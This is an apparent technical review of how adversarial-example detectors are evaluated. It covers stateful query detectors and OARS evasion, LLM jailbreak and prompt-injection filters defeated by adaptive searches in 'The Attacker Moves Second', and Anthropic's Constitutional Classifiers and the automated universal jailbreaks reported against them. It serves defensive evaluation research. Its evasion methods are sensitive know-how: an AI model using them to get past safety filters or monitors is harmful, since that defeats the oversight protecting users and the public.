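*On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that MagNet was less effective against EAD, an attack based on the L1 distance, even when the attacker didn't know about MagNet.

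Carlini and Wagner recommended that anyone claiming robustness in a grey-box setting test a transfer attack built on a copy of the defence. A transfer attack built on an unprotected classifier is not enough, because it is not designed to evade the detector.

### Detecting runs of similar queries

An attacker who has no good copy of the system can query the real one instead. NES (natural evolution strategies) estimates a gradient from the system's outputs on slightly different images. If the system returns only labels, NES estimates the probability of a class from how often nearby images receive that label. In a common setup, NES chooses four points around the current image and queries 50 neighbours of each, so one estimate takes 200 queries. The Boundary Attack starts from an image of the target class and moves towards the original in small steps, staying just inside the target class.

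Both attacks produce long runs of similar images, which a stateful detector looks for by comparing each query with earlier ones. It needs to recognise only the search for an adversarial example, not the final example itself, as the other detectors must.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built the first such detector. Comparing raw pixels would be easy to evade, since shifting an image slightly can greatly change its L2 distance from the original. They therefore trained a network to turn each image into a list of 256 numbers, placing similar images close together. For the codes $e_i, e_p$ of a similar pair and $e_j, e_n$ of a dissimilar pair, it minimised

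$$\|e_i-e_p\|_2^2 + \max\big(0,\; m^2-\|e_j-e_n\|_2^2\big).$$

The first term pulls similar images together. The second pushes different images apart until their distance reaches $m = \sqrt{10}$. Chen and colleagues created similar pairs by rotating, shifting, brightening or otherwise altering training images.

For each new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and computes their average distance from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the operator closes the account. The threshold was chosen so that a random stream of all the CIFAR-10 training images would trigger alarms on 0.1% of the images.

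The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 0.05. The attacks targeted a particular wrong class, except the last, which combined queries with a substitute model and targeted the next most likely class.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Mean detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| NES with random brightness | 55% | 13,500 | 264 |
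| NES with a trained autoencoder | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Boundary Attack with a trained autoencoder | 61% | 34,200 | 240 |
| Queries plus a substitute model | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

The unmodified attacks triggered a detection about every 51 queries, which is the highest rate possible because the detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. The attacks still succeeded every time, so an attacker who can keep opening accounts can still produce adversarial examples, but each one requires hundreds or thousands of accounts.

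The attacks with random brightness and autoencoders use "query blinding", an adaptive method that Chen and colleagues also introduced. This method changes each query to look different to the detector while still revealing something about the original query's label. The best version reduced detections to 97. The same attack would have caused only 12 detections if the detector had compared raw pixels instead of codes.

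Chen and colleagues also estimated the time and money needed to avoid detection with a single account, assuming the attacker knows when the next query would raise an alarm. If the operator stores each query for 100 hours, the attacker has to wait 97 times for stored queries to expire, which takes 9,700 hours, or more than a year. If the operator stores the last 10,000 queries, the attacker has to send about 970,000 queries, mostly unrelated images that push the suspicious ones out of storage. At \$1.50 per 1,000 queries, that costs about \$1,500, compared with \$20 without the detector.

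### Blacklight's shared memory

Closing accounts works only if new ones are expensive. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, argue that fake accounts cost so little that an attacker can easily defeat a detector that keeps a separate memory for each account. The 2019 detector cannot catch an attacker on an account that sends only 50 queries.

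Blacklight, which Li, Shan and colleagues published in 2022, keeps one record of past queries for all users and rejects suspicious queries instead of closing accounts, so opening more accounts doesn't help an attacker.

To compare images quickly, Blacklight rounds the pixel values, divides the image into segments and computes a hash of each segment, a short code that is the same for identical data and almost always different otherwise. The rounding removes many small changes, so similar images often share hashes. Blacklight keeps 50 hashes as the image's fingerprint, finds the most similar fingerprint in memory, and rejects the query if enough hashes match.

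The memory is finite, so the operator clears it about once a day. Blacklight's designers estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete the fastest successful attack. They reported a 0% success rate for a wide range of attacks, including ones with query blinding, and Feng and colleagues confirmed this.

### OARS, an attack that learns from rejections

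An attacker using query blinding has to choose how much to change each query. Changes that are too small don't prevent detection, and changes that are too large make the answers useless for finding an adversarial example. Feng and colleagues noticed that the attacker can find the right amount by seeing which queries the detector rejects.

Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS) has two stages. The attacker first uses test queries to learn how different two images must be for the detector to accept both. The attacker then runs an existing attack, keeping its queries at least that far apart and replacing any that the detector still rejects. The attacker doesn't need to know which stateful detector the service uses, or whether it uses one at all.

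Feng and colleagues added OARS to six query attacks, including NES and the Boundary Attack, and tested them on four stateful detectors. The detectors were active throughout, including during the first stage. Against the strongest detectors, the best OARS attack for each raised success rates from close to 0% to almost 100% on multiple data sets, with a practical number of queries. The researchers also tried several changes to the detectors, but success rates stayed high.

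Chen and colleagues had already considered this kind of leak. They estimated that an attacker could learn about 5.6 bits of information on the secret similarity measure from each closed account, and suggested delaying closures to reveal less. Rejecting individual queries makes learning easier for the attacker, who gets an answer to every test query without losing an account.

A stricter detector could reject queries that are further apart, but it would also reject more images from ordinary users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analyzes this trade-off and derives upper limits on detection rates for a general class of similarity measures.

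### A detector that also checks the order of answers

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) describes a detector intended to make the similarity test stricter without raising more false alarms. The detector first looks for groups of similar queries, then checks how the classifier's probabilities change over time.

The first phase resembles Blacklight but rounds more coarsely, in steps of 80 instead of 50. It also adds a secret offset and rounds some values up at random, which makes its behaviour harder to learn by probing. On CIFAR-10, it compares 45 randomly chosen windows of 20 pixel values and treats a query as similar if more than 33 match.

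Once a group contains at least 15 queries, the second phase takes the class predicted for the first query and follows its probability through the group. An attack chooses new queries based on earlier answers, so this probability tends to drift. In a group of similar but harmless images, Lee and colleagues expected it to vary without a pattern. They check for a pattern with the Ljung-Box test, whose standard formula is

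$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\hat\rho_k^2}{n-k},$$

where $n$ is the number of queries and $\hat\rho_k$ is the correlation between probabilities $k$ queries apart. The detector raises an alarm if $Q$ is so large that a sequence without a pattern would reach it less than 2.5% of the time.

They tested the first phase alone against OARS versions of two attacks that follow the decision boundary, the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump. They used 20 images and allowed up to 50,000 queries per attack.

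| Data | Attack with OARS | Success against Blacklight | Success against the new first phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | HopSkipJump | 35% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Boundary Attack | 55% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary Attack | 0% | 0% |

The ImageNet results suggest that the new detector is harder to evade than Blacklight, but the test has several weaknesses. It used only 20 images, and an attack with a true success rate of 14% would still fail on all 20 about 5% of the time. The query limit may also have been too low, since successful Boundary Attacks on Blacklight needed 41,073 queries on average. The attacks' 0% success rate against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 is hard to reconcile with the almost 100% that Feng and colleagues reported on multiple data sets. The test may have used weaker versions of the attacks, so their failure against the new detector is limited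 evidence of robustness.

Lee and colleagues also describe the outcome in two ways. In their results, they report that no attack succeeded, but in their discussion they write that OARS does produce adversarial examples, though only by adding "a substantial amount of noise". Both could be true if they excluded heavily altered images from the success rate. Their definition of success includes a query limit but no perturbation budget, so readers can't tell how much alteration they allowed.

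An adaptive test of the complete detector would also have to target the second phase, for example by changing the order of queries to disrupt the time pattern.

### False alarms on ordinary users

Stateful detectors can mistake ordinary use for an attack. A security camera sends thousands of nearly identical pictures, and a user may resend an image after losing the connection. The 0.1% false-positive rate from 2019 doesn't cover such cases, because it comes from a random stream of mostly unrelated images. Even on that stream, the detector would raise 50 false alarms over 50,000 images, and each could lead to the closure of a customer's account.

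Because Blacklight's memory of past queries is shared across customers, it may reject a popular picture when a second customer uploads it, even though neither customer did anything unusual. Rejecting only after many similar queries, as the 2019 detector does, would reduce this problem but give an attacker more queries before the first rejection.

Lee and colleagues measured false alarms on 100 sequences of 50 queries from each of four sources. They tuned one version of Blacklight to improve its overall accuracy. The table shows how many sequences each detector flagged.

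| Data | Detector | Attacks | Random images | Noisy copies of one image | Camera stills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Blacklight | 100 | 0 | 97 | 100 |
| | Blacklight, tuned | 53 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | New detector | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet | Blacklight | 100 | 18 | 76 | 96 |
| | Blacklight, tuned | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | New detector | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tuning Blacklight removed its false alarms but made it miss about half the attacks. The new detector avoided both errors, although these attacks didn't try to evade it. Its second phase could still raise false alarms on real video. If a person walks steadily towards a camera, the probability of "person" may rise from one frame to the next, and the detector treats that kind of pattern as an attack.

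In another experiment, Lee and colleagues mixed attacks with ordinary images and camera stills. They reported an average false-positive rate of 6% on ImageNet for the new detector and 42% for Blacklight. But they define this rate as the share of flagged queries that aren't part of an attack (100% minus precision), so it would rise if attacks were rarer.

### Attacks that need no queries

No stateful detector can notice an attacker who prepares an adversarial example on a substitute model and submits it once. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed combining their stateful detector with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples made against several other networks. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the success rate of an untargeted C&W transfer attack from 59.1% to 16.4%, but raised the error rate on ordinary images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

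The attacker's substitute in this test seems to have been an ordinary network, without the ensemble training. Carlini and Wagner defeated MagNet by copying the defence. An equivalent test here would use a substitute with the same adversarial training.

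## Evaluating detectors that screen text for language models

Companies that run language models often use detectors to screen the models' inputs, outputs, or both. These detectors look for two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a request worded to defeat the model's safety training, so that the model gives help it would normally refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads while working for someone else.

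The attacker has to fool the model and evade the detector at the same time. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes attacks that minimise a weighted sum of two losses, like those on image detectors. Attacks aimed only at the model tend to produce strange text that is easy to detect, but attacks that also targeted the detectors reduced detection rates to near zero. Harmless prompts that looked malicious raised the false-positive rate.

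### What makes text filters harder to test

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to these numbers, but can submit only real tokens. Suppose an embedding were a single number, with the current token at 1.0 and the nearest alternatives at 0.2 and 1.9. If the gradient points towards a higher number, a small step to 1.1 still rounds to the current token. A jump to 1.9 changes the text, but the slope at 1.0 is a poor guide to the loss at 1.9.

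A gradient attack on text can fail even without gradient masking, and it is slow. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a common attack of this kind, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to optimise about 20 tokens.

Text also has no agreed perturbation budget. A small enough change to an image doesn't change its correct label, but one added word can reverse the meaning of a request, and an attacker may rewrite the whole text. Authors therefore have to define their claim by listing the harmful tasks it covers, what the attacker can see and how many attempts the attacker gets. Because such a claim has no distance bound, critics can't use Tramèr's reduction to check whether it is plausible.

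Finally, evaluators have to judge whether an attack succeeded. An image classifier's error is easy to confirm, but a jailbreak counts only if the answer is harmful and detailed enough to matter. Evaluators often use another language model to judge this, and an attack can fool that model too. Prompt injections are easier to judge. AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an assistant with tools, checks whether the assistant carried out the attacker's task.

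Experts can disagree about whether a jailbreak has occurred. In June 2026, the US government restricted exports of two Anthropic models after a reported jailbreak. According to Techzine's *'Fix this code'*, Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who says she is the only outside expert to have read the report, maintains that no jailbreak occurred and that the model did ordinary defensive work.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of search

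In *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences for language models: three that add or rearrange text in the prompt, three that retrain the model, and six detectors. They used four kinds of search:

- a gradient attack, GCG
- reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to write better attacks by rewarding its progress
- an automated search, in which a language model revises earlier attempts using feedback
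- a competition with over 500 participants and \$20,000 in prizes

The researchers chose the methods they expected to work on each defence. They used the gradient attack only on a defence that adds protective text to the prompt, and the attack succeeded 96% of the time. They used reinforcement learning against that defence and three others, and tested the remaining eight with the automated search and the competition. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

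Four of the detectors are stand-alone filters: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The first three are small language models trained on ordinary prompts and known attacks. The automated search received each filter's confidence score and decision as feedback, but no gradients.

The other two detectors rely on information the attacker isn't supposed to have. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the model takes the same action again, MELON flags the material as containing a hidden instruction. Data Sentinel prompts another model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the input, and flags the input if the model fails.

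The table gives results on AgentDojo for five of the detectors. All columns except the last use Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with the benchmark.

| Detector | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Median queries to first success | Search succeeds, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
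| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

PIGuard resisted the search best, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would keep this advantage if tuned to an acceptable false-positive rate. PromptGuard gave very little protection, though it barely interfered with ordinary tasks.

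The figures for Protect AI are not quite comparable with the others. The researchers left out tasks in which the filter wrongly flagged the secret the attacker wanted as an attack and removed it, so the figures omit some failed attacks. More generally, the search might have done better with more runs or queries, since it ran only once per scenario, with at most 800 queries.

Secrecy helped the other two detectors only a little. With Llama 3.3 70B as the protected model, the search evaded MELON 76% of the time when the attacking model had no information about the detector, and 95% of the time when it had the design. The Data Sentinel paper had reported almost no missed attacks, even against GCG. Attacks using reinforcement learning evaded Data Sentinel in every case, and the protected model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without a defence.

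### People compared with the automated search

People and the search attacked the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares up to several hundred people with a single run of a program. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

The success rate per submission is a poor measure of a filter's strength. In one task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard in place and 9.3% succeeded without it. A filter that blocks text should not make attacks easier, so the difference probably reflects who attempted each version of the task and how often.

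### Why fixed lists of attacks misled

The results for GPT-5 Mini show one way a fixed list can mislead. The standard template never worked on this model, even without a detector, so testing any detector with that template would have shown perfect protection. The search succeeded 75% of the time on the same model without a detector.

Like image detectors trained on one attack, filters trained on known attacks may detect only similar ones, and public test lists contain wording similar to those known attacks. Many of the successful injections in *The Attacker Moves Second* contained nothing obviously harmful and looked like routine workplace instructions. A filter could not reject them without also rejecting much ordinary text.

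Some newer tests let the attacker revise failed attempts. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) defines success before each test, starts with injections found on web pages, and uses the target's response to rewrite those that fail. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets. When ordinary program code checked outgoing replies, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. This result doesn't extend to jailbreak filters, because checking a reply for a particular secret is probably much easier than recognising harmful advice in any wording.

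A test can also be adaptive without being strong. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) replaced words with synonyms to evade one part of its filter, but the complete filter then caught more attacks than it did with the original text. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports that a random search aimed at its filter found no successful attacks. This is better evidence than a test on a fixed list of attacks, but it covers only one method of attack.

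### Anthropic's filter in public tests

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of a filter it uses in practice. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that guard Anthropic's model Claude. One checks the request, and the other checks the answer as Claude writes it and can stop it partway. The researchers trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

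They aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, strategies that reliably get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field. A single harmful answer therefore doesn't refute their claim. They focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

In the first test, about 183 of the 405 people invited to attack a prototype actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to \$15,000. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports they submitted succeeded on all ten questions. However, the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for practical use.

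The grading was easier to exploit than the filter. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports often used very long answers, which gained points through volume, or rephrased the questions until they seemed harmless. One apparent universal jailbreak was due to a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had triggered.

An improved version increased refusals on Claude.ai by only 0.38 percentage points and raised computing costs by 23.7%. It reduced the success rate of a set of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. For a week in February 2025, Anthropic then invited the public to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on over 300,000 chats.

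Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end of the week, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that the test was easier than a real attack because participants got quick feedback from an automatic grader, and the company did not update the filter or investigate people who kept triggering it. The grader's mistakes affected only 0.26% of submissions.

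### The 2026 version

The original output classifier evaluated answers without the request, so it sometimes missed harmful answers in disguised language. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with one that evaluates the request and answer together. To save computing time, they then added a first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In the final version, this first stage is a linear classifier applied to Claude's internal activations.

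In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets at least half the normal detail on more than five of eight questions. A universal jailbreak does so on all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
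| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final version clearly uses less computation, but whether it is more robust is less certain. If it were no better than the system with separate classifiers, we would expect 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and the chance of finding at most one would be about 12%. If it were no better than the two-stage system, that chance would be about 48%. Both estimates treat attempts as independent, which they are not. A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests, and some of those refusals are presumably correct.

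Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote on the two-stage system that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks, using substantial effort and automated tools.

In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues reported what they believe is the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's deployed filter. Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier one. The attack required about 660,000 queries and \$330, but it took months to develop, and the team used accounts that were exempt from bans. Because the attack triggered many alarms, the researchers recommend monitoring patterns across queries, as stateful detectors do for images. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*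 (2026), the same attack evaded the latest deployed filter on 92–100% of 25 harmful biology questions, depending on which of three Claude models the filter guarded.

The filter may still be useful despite these results, since Anthropic designed it mainly to stop less skilled attackers who have less time and can make fewer queries. But even a strong filter protects only the traffic it screens. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an internal setting disabled blocking for roughly 50,000 contractors. The setting also disabled logging, so nobody could review the flagged exchanges without going back to the raw transcripts.

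## Judging a published evaluation: five detectors from 2026

Researchers continue to propose detectors for images, and readers usually have to judge a new one from the paper alone. Five preprints from 2026 show what to look for. All the results below come from the designers' own tests, so the reader mainly has to judge the attacks:

- What do the researchers claim, and at what false-positive rate?
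- Does the attack's objective include the detector's score?
- How does the objective weight the two goals, and did anyone tune the weight?
- Does the attack use the same reference data and random choices as the detector?
- Did the researchers vary the perturbation budget, check that the attack had converged and release their code?

### Five designs

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner found that a statistical test on whole batches couldn't tell C&W examples from ordinary images. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, propose a more sensitive test. They take the values $h$ from one of the classifier's last layers and compare a batch of incoming images with a reference set of ordinary ones. Their first measure is the spread of a set $Z$ of $m$ images,

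$$V(Z) = 1 - \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} k\big(h(z_i),h(z_j)\big),$$

where the similarity $k$ is 1 for identical values. If the average similarity is 0.5 in the reference set and 0.3 in the batch, the spreads are 0.5 and 0.7, and the test uses their squared difference, 0.04. For the second measure, USAD adds random noise to each image several times and compares how the layer's values vary. It then combines both measures and flags the batch if the result is higher than for 95% of random splits of the pooled images.

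Two of the detectors protect vision-language models such as CLIP, which turn images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. An image and a matching caption have similar embeddings, so the model can classify a photograph by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a dog". *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies four familiar scores to these models: the average distance to the nearest neighbours, LID, kernel density and the Mahalanobis distance. Each score measures how far an image lies from ordinary ones.

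In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) instead compare each image with 70 general captions about animals, vehicles, food and other subjects. They summarise the 70 similarities in 43 numbers, such as the average for each subject and the change when they slightly shift or blur the image. A small network trained on ordinary and adversarial images turns these numbers into a score.

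A detector that reads a classifier's inner layers usually stops working when the operator replaces the classifier. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) avoids retraining the whole detector. It summarises four stages of the classifier as four lists of 128 numbers, and a small network analyses how the lists relate to each other. When the classifier changes, *GraphRectify* keeps this network and trains only the part that produces the lists. That part includes a small correction based on the old classifier's values for the same image, so the old classifier has to keep running.

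*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes the fifth detector, a second classifier called the verifier. It starts as a copy of the original classifier and learns to correctly label adversarial examples that fool the original. During training, these examples also imitate the target class's "signature", a set of internal values typical of that class. The system rejects an image if the verifier gives a low probability to the classifier's label. If the classifier outputs "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.1, the suspicion score is 0.9.

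### The claims and their false-positive rates

Zhou and colleagues prove that USAD flags an ordinary batch at most 5% of the time if the batch comes from the same source as the reference set. With batches of ten, a million ordinary images could cause 5,000 false alarms. An alarm also doesn't identify which images in the batch are adversarial.

An attacker may fill only part of a batch with adversarial images. In a test with ordinary PGD and batches of 50, USAD flagged every batch that contained 30 or more adversarial images, 90% of those with 20, and 35% of those with ten. The spread measure alone flagged 78% of the batches with ten, so adding the second measure weakened the test here.

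The verifier rejected between 5.1% and 5.6% of ordinary images, depending on the data set. It is the only one of the five detectors with published detection rates for single images under an adaptive attack. On CIFAR-10, it detected 38.8% of adversarial examples at a 5% false-positive rate and 21.5% at 1%.

The other papers give less useful figures. The response-profile detector caught 92.9% of adversarial examples at a 5% false-positive rate, but only in an oblivious test. In their main text, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also give false-positive rates only for oblivious attacks. For GraphRectify, Vashagh and Razavi-Far report the area under the ROC curve and 70.8% accuracy at a fixed threshold, but accuracy doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms.

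GeoDetect also comes with a theorem that adversarial embeddings are, on average, further from ordinary embeddings than ordinary embeddings are from each other. The derivation assumes an attacker who makes the embeddings as different as possible from ordinary ones. An attacker who knows about GeoDetect would try to do the opposite, so we can infer little about adaptive attacks from the theorem.

### Oblivious and adaptive results

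The main improvement since 2017 is that all five papers include attacks aimed at the detector. Two of them also attack each competing detector separately, which makes the comparisons fairer. For the verifier, the researchers checked that every adversarial example they counted fooled the classifier and stayed within the budget.

With an L-infinity budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, USAD flagged every batch of ten PGD examples. Against the adaptive attack, it flagged 81.8% of batches of ten and 99.8% of batches of 20. Attacking its two measures separately cut the detection rate for batches of ten to 18.6% for the spread measure and 38.8% for the noise measure. The adaptive attack may have done worse because lowering both measures at once is hard, or because the combined objective is difficult to optimise. Running the full detector on the examples made against each single measure would help show which.

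GeoDetect's results depend heavily on which score it uses. In a test of matching images with captions, the nearest-neighbour score had an area under the ROC curve of almost 1.00 against many oblivious attacks, but adaptive attacks reduced it to between 0.50 (guessing) and 0.74. Another score, LID, often did better against adaptive attacks, with areas of up to 0.95, but in one case its area fell from 0.99 to 0.32. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that GeoDetect "remains robust", but their nearest-neighbour results don't support this.

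In eight of the 40 comparisons for GeoDetect, the adaptive attack evaded the detector less often than the oblivious one. This should not happen, because a competent adaptive attacker can always use the oblivious attack instead. However, all eight cases come from two models for which the researchers used a smaller reference batch in the adaptive test. This changed the detector itself, which may explain some of the difference.

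The response-profile detector's average area under the ROC curve on CIFAR-10 was 0.995 against three oblivious attacks and 0.793 against adaptive versions of them. On STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes, the average fell from 0.986 to 0.838. Four geometric detectors did worse in the same adaptive tests, with averages of at most 0.752.

The researchers also tested a simple detector that uses only the classifier's confidence. On Tiny-ImageNet, with one of the three image networks, it slightly outperformed response profiles against four of five oblivious attacks, with areas above 0.99. In the verifier paper, an adaptive attack reduced the area for the same kind of detector to 0.03, though with a different classifier and on CIFAR-10. A high score against oblivious attacks is therefore very weak evidence, even for a new and more complicated detector.

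Neither GraphRectify nor the verifier has a published oblivious result. GraphRectify's average area under adaptive attacks was 0.877, compared with 0.840 for detectors trained from scratch on the new classifier. With 1% of the training data, training from scratch did better, at 0.789 compared with GraphRectify's 0.764.

On CIFAR-10, the verifier had an area of 0.791 at a budget of 8/255 and accepted 57.2% of the examples that fooled the classifier. Without training on adversarial examples, the area fell to about 0.01. The signatures did not help detection. A verifier trained without them had an area of 0.832, although it was less accurate on ordinary images.

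The verifier did much worse against an L2 attack with a limit of 3.0, accepting 95.6% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10. An L-infinity change of 8/255 to a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 distance of at most 1.74, so this attack could make larger changes, measured by L2 distance, than any used to train the verifier. On STL-10, the verifier accepted only 37.6%. At STL-10's original size of 96 × 96 pixels, an L-infinity change of 8/255 can have an L2 distance of up to 5.2. If the researchers kept that size, the L2 limit was relatively much stricter on STL-10.

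### How the attacks weight the two goals

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues subtract 0.1 times the detector's score from the attack's main loss. They use the same weight for nearest-neighbour distance and LID, but these scores have different scales, so a weight that suits one may be far too small or too large for the other. They also tried an attack that needs no weight because it switches between fooling the model and evading the detector. They report that GeoDetect remained robust to it, but give those results only in an appendix.

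GraphRectify's test attacks maximise the classifier's loss minus the detector's loss, with equal weights. The attack with the most steps was the least successful at evading the detector:

| Attack | Steps | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 1 | 0.836 |
| PGD | 20 | 0.874 |
| C&W-style | 40 | 0.885 |
| AutoPGD-style | 100 | 0.912 |

This resembles one warning sign of masked gradients, which is that a one-step attack beats an iterative one. The comparison with the one-step attack is inconclusive because the area also counts images that failed to fool the classifier, and one-step attacks tend to produce more of those. But the 100-step attack should still do at least as well as the 20-step one.

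The objective may be the cause, because it can favour an image that fools the classifier by a wide margin over one that narrowly evades both networks. With more steps, the attack can keep raising a classifier loss that is already high enough.

The researchers don't report the weights in the test attacks on the verifier, or the objective they used against response profiles. Zhou and colleagues describe their objective as raising the classifier's loss while lowering the detector's measure, but don't give the weight in the main text. None of the five papers describes tuning the weight in its main text.

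### Reference data, randomness and missing gradients

GeoDetect compares each image with a batch of ordinary images. In the adaptive test, the attacker and the detector used different batches. This is realistic if the operator keeps the batch secret or changes it often, but an attacker can prepare for an unknown batch by averaging gradients over many batches, as in expectation over transformation. USAD raises the same problem with its reference set and its random noise, and its main text doesn't explain how the attack handled either.

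GraphRectify could hide part of its gradient. Its code treats the old classifier's values as constants, which is reasonable in training because the old classifier shouldn't change. But in an attack, changing a pixel also changes those values. Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't say whether their attacks included this part of the gradient. The effect may be small, since the correction can change each number by at most 0.1. A hidden gradient also can't fully explain why the 100-step attack was weak, because detectors trained from scratch, which don't use the old classifier, showed the same drop in success between 20 and 100 steps.

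### The answers in one table

The table shows the results and the answers to the remaining questions. "Not in main text" means that an appendix may give the answer.

| Question | USAD | GeoDetect | Response profiles | GraphRectify | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Batches of ten flagged | AUC for nearest neighbours; LID | Mean AUC, three attacks | Mean AUC, four attacks | AUC, PGD |
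| Data | CIFAR-10 | Flickr30k, COCO | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, STL-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
| Oblivious result | 100% | 0.33–1.00; 0.74–1.00 | 0.995 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Adaptive result | 81.8% | 0.50–0.74; 0.32–0.95 | 0.793 | 0.877 | 0.791 |
| False-positive rate in adaptive test | 5% of batches | Not in main text | Not reported | Not reported | 1% and 5% |
| Detector in attack objective | Yes | Yes | Yes, formula not reported | Yes | Yes |
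| Weight on detector | Not in main text | 0.1 | Not reported | Equal to classifier | Not reported |
| Weight tuned | Not in main text | Not in main text | Not reported | No | Not reported |
| Same reference data and randomness | Not in main text | Different batch | Not reported | Path through old classifier not reported | No reference data or randomness |
| Adaptive results at several budgets | Not in main text | Not in main text | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
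| Convergence check | Not in main text | Not in main text | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Code released | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |

Zhou and colleagues vary the budget from 1/255 to 8/255 for oblivious attacks, and report near-perfect detection of batches of 50 at 4/255 and above. Detection can improve with the budget because larger changes are easier to notice, so these results can't replace detection rates across budgets for an adaptive attack.

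For the verifier, three L-infinity attacks gave areas within 0.001 of each other on CIFAR-10. This suggests that more searching of the same kind wouldn't help much, but all three attacks use similar gradient steps and may share a weakness.

### The most useful next experiment for each

A tester should attack USAD with a mixed batch, controlling ten of its 50 images. The tester would optimise those ten together, using separate reference images and fresh noise, and count only the ones that fool the classifier. USAD already missed 65% of such batches when the attack wasn't designed to evade it, so an adaptive attack would show whether it offers any useful protection against an attacker who sends few adversarial images.

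GeoDetect's LID score needs to be tested against an attack that averages over many reference batches and tries a wide range of weights. If the area under the curve stayed near 0.9 under that attack on the models where it is now highest, the claim of robustness would be much stronger for those models.

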